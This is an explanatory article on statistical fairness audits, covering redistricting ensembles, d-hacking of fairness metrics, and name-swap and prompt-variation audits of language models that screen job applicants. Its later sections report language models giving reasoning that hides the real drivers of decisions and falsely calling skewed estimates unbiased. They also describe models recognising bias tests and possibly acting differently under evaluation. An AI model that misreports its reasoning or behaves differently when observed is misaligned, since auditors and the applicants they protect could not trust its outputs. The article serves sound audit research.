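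B can't prevent this by having its own voter in the middle row vote for A, because it would then lose its only seat. Brubach and colleagues also found a possible strategy of this kind in North Carolina's voting data, assuming the Democrats did not respond. A party seems unlikely to persuade thousands of supporters to vote for its opponents, and analysts usually score plans with several elections, so choosing a plan from the permitted range is far easier.

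The local tests have a different loophole. Because they compare a plan with its neighbours, they can miss a bias that survives small changes, and a mapmaker can pass by choosing a plan whose neighbours are just as biased. Tam gives an example from Duchin's 2018 report for the governor of Pennsylvania, which compared two plans with their neighbours. The governor's proposed plan had a mean-median difference of 0.03, which was ordinary among its neighbours but would have been at the far edge of the comparison set for the 2011 plan. Tam considers this a flaw in the test, but it follows from what the test measures.

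### D-hacking

Developers can make a model look fair by trying many tests and reporting the most favourable one. Black, Gillis and Hall, in *D-Hacking* (2024), call this discrimination hacking, or d-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which researchers analyse their data in different ways until a result looks significant. It can happen in good faith, because a developer searching for a fair model will naturally keep the one that looks fairest, even if it looks fair only on the test data.

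They demonstrated this with mortgage applications from Boston. They trained four common types of model on ten random splits of the data into training and test sets, using Fairlearn to reduce the gap between men's and women's approval rates. The table gives each type's average gap and its gap on the split most favorable to logistic regression.

| Type of model | Average gap over ten splits (points) | Gap on the chosen split (points) |
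|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| Logistic regression | 20.1 | 6.7 |
| Random forest | 9.5 | 10.9 |
| Support vector machine | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Logistic regression had by far the largest average gap, but a lender that reported only the chosen split could present it as the fairest of the four models. The same was true with the German Credit data, where the gap for logistic regression was 9.2 points on average but 0.8 on the chosen split. That result is less convincing because it was never clear that logistic regression was the least fair model there. The four average gaps were within about a point of one another, and the test sets were apparently small, at about 200 people each.

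The choice of place also affects the gap. When Black and colleagues trained models on data from one area of Boston and tested them on data from another, the gap for logistic regression grew from 8.7 to 30.6 points. It also grew for the other three types of model, and for all four on a separate income dataset. A firm could therefore report results from the area where its model does best and sell the model everywhere.

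A firm can also choose its measure of fairness. It could, for example, report equal approval rates while refusing more of the qualified applicants from one group. In the multiverse analysis by Simson and colleagues, changing only the evaluation could move most models' fairness scores across nearly the whole scale.

Each combination of these choices gives an unfair model another chance to pass. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of passing any one test, and the firm tries 20 combinations of seed, test set and measure. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Tests that share data are not independent, so the real chance would usually be lower, but still well above 10%.

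### Safeguards

Fixing the criteria in advance stops experts and firms from choosing them to suit a result. The ALARM Project, for example, generated its Ohio ensemble before the state published its first map after the 2020 census, so nobody could suspect it of tuning the ensemble against that map. But Herschlag and colleagues point out that the ensemble therefore could not reflect the nonpartisan policies the legislature later expressed. Using one ensemble generated before the legislature states its policies and another that reflects them is better than relying on either, because a legislature can also express policies that suit its map.

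Announcing a test gives mapmakers a target. A court can reduce this problem by treating the test as evidence, not as a guarantee that a passing plan is lawful. The court can then consider how close the plan is to the limit and which alternatives the mapmakers rejected.

Black and colleagues recommend that model developers register their fairness tests in advance and document every analysis they run. They argue that discrimination law already requires plaintiffs to show that a disparity did not result from chance or from one convenient measurement, and that a firm claiming its model is fair should have to meet a similar standard. Registration is useful only if an auditor can check that the developer hadn't already seen the results, so the training records matter here too.

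Using several scores helps if they detect different things. In the ensembles that Tapp and colleagues drew, the number of Democratic seats and the efficiency gap were 99% correlated, so a plan that passes on one will nearly always pass on the other. Some scores, such as the partisan bias score in the power tests by Clark and colleagues, add almost no protection. Seat counts and ordered district margins are a better pair, because the margins can show packing and cracking even when the number of seats is normal. Each extra score also requires a correction for multiple testing.

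Whoever builds the ensemble can also decide the result by adding unsuitable alternatives. In the invented bank audit described earlier, nine of 999 retrained models had a gap at least as large as the deployed model's, and p was 0.01. If the bank supplied code that also produced 200 poorly designed models with gaps larger than the deployed model's, p would rise to (1 + 209) ÷ (1,199 + 1) = 0.175, and the deployed model would look ordinary. The auditor should therefore decide what to vary and should run the training, and the bank should have to justify any option it wants to add or remove.

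Independence is hard to find in redistricting. Tam observes that experts who testify repeatedly almost always work for the same party. She contrasts this with DNA profiling, which laboratories had tested for other purposes before courts relied on it. Her proposal to check every sampler against complete lists of plans is good, provided the check uses the distribution the sampler is meant to draw from. Agreement between ensembles built by opposing sides would be even more persuasive.

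Fresh data are the best protection against d-hacking, because a developer can't choose a seed to suit applicants who have not yet applied. Black and colleagues suggest that developers also give customers a tool to test a model on their own applicants, which would reveal gaps that appear only in some places. In redistricting, later elections provide fresh data, but the vote can swing, as it did in Ohio in 2026, so they are better evidence of whether an advantage lasted than of what the mapmakers intended.

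Fresh data don't reveal a bias that all the alternatives share if the new data use the same label. New patients' bills would have confirmed the health-care tool's predictions year after year. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they also had records of how sick the patients were.

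## Testing language models that rank or select people

An employer can now screen applicants without building a model. It writes instructions, called a prompt, and sends them with each application to a general-purpose language model such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which replies with a score, a ranking or a yes or no. In the suit over Workday's screening software, a federal judge ruled in June 2026 that the company must face class-action claims of discrimination against Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) note in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*

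The neutral alternatives to a language model's decisions are hard to identify. Outsiders can't retrain the model, so they can't sample its Rashomon set. No rulebook lists its criteria either, since a prompt may ask only for the strongest candidates. An auditor can still change the model's input, or switch to another vendor's model, and see whether the results change. The table lists three such comparisons, after a simpler one that needs only a finished shortlist.

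| What the auditor changes | What stays fixed | Null hypothesis | What an extreme result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group labels on a finished shortlist | The applicants and the decisions | Selection is unrelated to group | The groups fared differently, for whatever reason |
| The name in each file | The model, the prompt and the rest of the file | Names signalling different groups get the same decisions on average | The model responds to the name or to something it suggests |
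| The prompt, the order of applicants or the random seed | The model and the applicants | The employer's set-up is a random draw from the reasonable ones | The employer's set-up produces an unusual gap |
| The vendor | The applicants and the prompt | The employer's model is a random draw from those on the market | Other available models produce smaller gaps |

### Shuffling the labels on a shortlist

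Suppose a language model picks 10 of 40 applicants for interviews. Groups X and Y have 20 applicants each, and the shortlist contains eight from X and two from Y. The selection rates are 40% and 10%, a gap of 30 percentage points.

A permutation test shows how often chance would produce such a gap. The auditor leaves the shortlist alone, reassigns the 40 group labels at random and calculates the gap again. Suppose that 324 of 9,999 reassignments give a gap of at least 30 points in favour of X. The rank formula gives

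p = (1 + 324) ÷ (9,999 + 1) = 0.0325

In this small example, the auditor could also count the possibilities. There are 847,660,528 ways to choose ten people from 40, and 3.2% of them include at least eight from X. An auditor who would have objected to a gap in either direction should double this to about 6.5%.

The test treats all 40 people as equally likely to be chosen, which makes sense only if the two groups are equally qualified. If the job requires a licence, which 12 applicants from X and six from Y hold, and the model chose only licence holders, the auditor should shuffle labels among those 18 people. At least eight of the ten places now go to X in 20% of the possible reassignments, so the same shortlist looks ordinary. But if the job doesn't need a licence, this adjustment would hide the source of the disparity. Equal selection rates can mislead too, because a model may select too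 few people from a better-qualified group.

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, studied 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They asked GPT-3.5 to rate each applicant from 1 to 5, using the résumé and a transcript of a video interview. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than white applicants. If a 4 was enough, white applicants passed more often, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates were nearly equal. These comparisons could not separate bias from differences in qualifications.

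### Changing only the name

The researchers therefore made the applicants equally qualified by producing eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, with changes to the name, pronouns and similar details. Social scientists have used such correspondence experiments on human employers for decades. All eight models they tested rated women somewhat higher than men, and most rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants somewhat higher than white ones. In the journal version, *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the researchers suggest that the cause is post-training, the later stage of training in which developers try, among other things, to correct a model's biases.

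Gao and colleagues ran a larger experiment on 14 models. Each model made yes-or-no decisions on 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was distinctively Black or white. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, gave the two profiles different answers in 1,396 pairs. It chose the applicant with the white name in 953 of these and the one with the Black name in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs.

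Swapping the names within a pair is another permutation test, but this one doesn't require the groups of real applicants to be equally qualified. If race made no difference, each of the 1,396 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss. The expected number in favour of white names would be 698, with a standard deviation of about 19, so the observed 953 is more than 13 standard deviations above that. Several pairs shared a job posting, so they were not independent, but Gao and colleagues allowed for this and reached the same conclusion.

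Of the 13 newer models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. The two smallest of the nine gaps are not significant after correcting for testing 14 models.

An average gap can hide many changed decisions. The model with the 3.01-point gap, a small version of Llama 3.1, changed its answer in 3,643 pairs (15%). About 2,180 of these changes favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Some of the changes may have nothing to do with race, since a model might react to any change of name. An auditor can check this by swapping one white name for another and counting how often the answer changes.

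Unlike an ensemble of maps or retrained models, paired files show what caused a difference in results. If only the name changed, the name must be responsible. The auditor needs permission to send requests but no training data or code, and can repeat the test thousands of times. A difference is also evidence that the model treats otherwise identical applicants differently, which should matter even to regulators who have abandoned disparate impact.

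The main weakness of using names is that a name is only one signal of group membership. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) finds that different cues for the same group are not interchangeable. Across 14.8 million prompts, the choice of cue affected even the direction of the measured bias, according to a summary of the study in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026). Names can suggest social class as well as race.

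A model may also infer an applicant's group from the rest of the file, which a name swap leaves unchanged. When Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the models could still often infer the applicant's race and gender, and the gaps in pass rates hardly changed. A model that ignored names but marked people down for something more common in one group would pass a name-swap audit.

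Some of the criteria that models use would not occur to an auditor. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026), 11 language models wrote cover letters for the same 50 candidates, and nine models then scored the applications. The scores depended on which model had written the letter, and letters from models that ran on local computers received lower scores. If applicants in one group are less able to pay for the favoured writing tools, this preference will produce a disparity that an auditor can't detect by changing the names on applications.

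### Changing the prompt, the order and the seed

The employer chooses the prompt, much as a legislature chooses a map. Suppose an auditor writes 199 other prompts that would suit the same job, and three of them produce a gap at least as large as the employer's. The p-value is (1 + 3) ÷ (199 + 1) = 0.02, and the employer could have avoided most of the gap by wording its prompt differently. As in a multiverse analysis, though, the p-value depends on which alternatives the auditor includes.

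Mild rewording of a prompt often makes little difference to the results. Gaebler and colleagues made four new versions of their prompt by having a model translate it into a foreign language and back. They also told GPT-3.5 to follow anti-discrimination guidelines, and in another test they replaced the Texas district with a mostly white one in West Virginia. The disparities stayed much the same.

Adding realistic detail to prompts can change the results far more. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps close to zero with simple prompts that included a warning against bias. They then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details, three leading commercial models selected Black candidates for interview at a rate 6 to 9 percentage points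 higher than white candidates with the same résumé. Across all tests, the gaps reached 12 points and always favoured Black and female candidates.

The pattern was hard to predict. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. An auditor who only reworded the simple prompt would have missed these results, so the ensemble should include the context the employer actually supplies.

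Reading the model's explanations cannot replace the comparison. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision depended on the candidate's apparent race or gender, and its reasoning never mentioned either. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions outside hiring. In one task, a user promised to donate to a good cause if the model's estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until the figures fell on that side, while stating that the figures were unbiased.

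The format of the question may also matter. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) gave 14 models requests for help with rent, medical bills or education. When the models rated one request at a time on a five-point scale, they gave Black claimants 0.09 points more than white claimants. When they ranked several requests together, Black and white claimants did equally well, but Asian claimants ranked 0.067 places lower than white claimants. These effects are tiny. By comparison, claimants who had lost a job through no fault of their own received hundreds of dollars more than those who had quit.

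Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and chose the main test in advance. None of their 36 planned comparisons between racial or gender groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, yes-or-no decisions for Black and white applicants differed by 0.2 points, with a margin of error of less than half a point.

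This result is consistent with Karvonen and Marks. Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company details, and the earlier study also found almost no bias with such prompts. Vohra and Ravikiran also had only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision. Their finding is good evidence that current models treat names about equally in simple hiring tasks, but an employer using a longer prompt would need its own audit.

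The order in which applicants were listed affected the rankings at least as much as any measured group difference. Among four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. An employer can remove this advantage by shuffling the order and averaging the results. Unless an auditor does the same, a group that happens to appear first more often will seem to be favoured.

Varying the prompt can introduce errors of its own. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's tests, new wording seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points relative to white ones. But the test had paired the two groups with different applications, and the effect shrank to 0.01 points when the comparison used the same applications.

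An auditor learns less from changing only the random seed. Many audits set the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer whatever the seed. At a higher temperature, repeated runs show whether an applicant's place in the ranking depends on chance.

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of reliability using records of homeless households and emergency patients. They had models choose between two people at a time and combined the choices into a ranking. Within a run, a model's choices can be contradictory, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C, and C ahead of A. Its ranking can also change from one run to the next. Llama's choices were the most consistent within runs, while Qwen's rankings changed least between them, so an agency should check both kinds of consistency. Pokharel and colleagues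 acknowledge that neither check would detect a model that ranked one group too low every time.

### Comparing vendors

Comparing vendors is useful in practice because every alternative is a product the employer could use. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, 13 models showed no significant gap in favour of white names, so an employer still relying on GPT-3.5 could have switched to any of them. If one of them selected good workers as well as GPT-3.5 did, it would be a natural candidate for a less discriminatory alternative.

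The comparison is a weak significance test. The lowest p-value the rank formula can give is 1 ÷ 10, when the employer's model has the largest gap of the ten. The ten models also aren't a random sample from any population, since a few companies chose to build them.

Models from different vendors can also share a bias, which cancels out when they are compared, as it does among retrained models. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, tested fairly small models from ten providers on 76 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates while the researchers varied one candidate's name and graduation date. All ten finished models were less likely to choose that candidate if the date implied an older person. The gap ranged from 1.2 to 12.7 points, so a model with a seven-point gap would look ordinary in this group.

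Screening products with different brand names may agree partly because they pass applications to the same underlying model. If five vendors do this, five clean audits amount to one audit repeated five times. Outsiders may not be able to tell that the products share a model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the test questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

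Models with separate origins make similar mistakes too. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed. More accurate models agreed more. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and subtracted a human rating from each score to estimate the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between these errors was about 0.65.

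If *n* models have errors with correlation *r*, their average is about as reliable as the average of *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) independent models. With 20 models and a correlation of 0.65, that is 1.5 independent models. The true number is probably higher, because any mistake in the human rating counts as an error for every model, which inflates the correlation. The correlation is also for errors about individuals, and the models' gaps between groups could be more or less correlated. Still, agreement among 20 vendors is much weaker evidence of neutrality than it would be if their models' errors were independent.

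Shared judgements also affect applicants directly. Bone and colleagues counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models usually preferred the other candidate. Post-training raised the share of excluded candidates from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more about skills and experience. Agreement about qualifications may benefit employers, but the post-trained models excluded 20.1% of older candidates, compared with 14.5% of younger ones with the same qualifications.

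A vendor's overall figures can conceal problems at particular employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analyzes four million real applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a vendor whose models, which are not language models, score applicants on online games. Over all applications, the selection rate for Black applicants was 90% of the rate for white applicants, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But 10.6% of the individual positions with enough data failed the rule by a statistically significant margin, even after correction for multiple testing. Audits, including those of language models, should therefore test a model on the job the employer uses it for.

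### Models that recognise the test

Unlike a map, which stays the same when an expert examines it, a language model may respond differently if the prompt looks like a test. Lukk's study seems to show this. When the models had to divide $10,000 among people whose requests differed only in their names, the typical model split the money equally every time. The average gap between white claimants and other groups was $36. The gap rose to $121 when the requests also told different stories, which disguised the purpose of the test.

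Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the obvious version as a bias test. They may also have given equal amounts because that is correct when people have identical needs. The $121 is the average size of gaps in either direction, so random variation between stories would increase it even if the models had no bias.

As a control, Vohra and Ravikiran included some rankings in which the candidates had identical files and names from the same group, and differed only in a detail such as a hobby. The models tied these candidates every time, as they did when the names signalled different races. When asked what the request was for, they described it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time in both cases. The ties therefore don't show that a model is hiding a racial preference.

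In the disguised rankings, the models' output mentioned being tested, unprompted, only 2% of the time, and there was still no significant racial gap. To check that the method could detect one, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities to the triage results. When they added a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations, the method recovered 0.48, but it could not reliably detect disparities of 0.10 or less. Every audit that reports no bias should include a check like this, because otherwise readers can't tell whether the model is fair or the test is too insensitive to detect bias.

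Research outside hiring shows that models often detect tests, but results differ on how much this affects their behavior. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity differed between test prompts and ordinary ones in all six models it examined. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) found that making it more obvious that a prompt was a test changed the gender bias they measured. But *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at noticeably different rates when they appeared to be observed.

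Measuring whether a model recognizes a test is itself difficult. When the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested had to pick a purpose from a list, they identified 70% of the disguised rankings as fairness tests, but also 74% of the rankings that contained no group difference. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found that a question that reveals one model's awareness of a test can work no better than chance on another.

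The safest course is to make the audit resemble ordinary use. The auditor can send one file per request, as Gao and colleagues did, so the model never receives the two versions together, and can include the employer's full prompt. If the employer cooperates, the auditor can mix the altered files with real applications. Shuffling the labels on past shortlists avoids the problem completely, because the model made those decisions before the audit began. But the applicants on a real shortlist are different people, so the auditor must again find out whether the groups were equally qualified.
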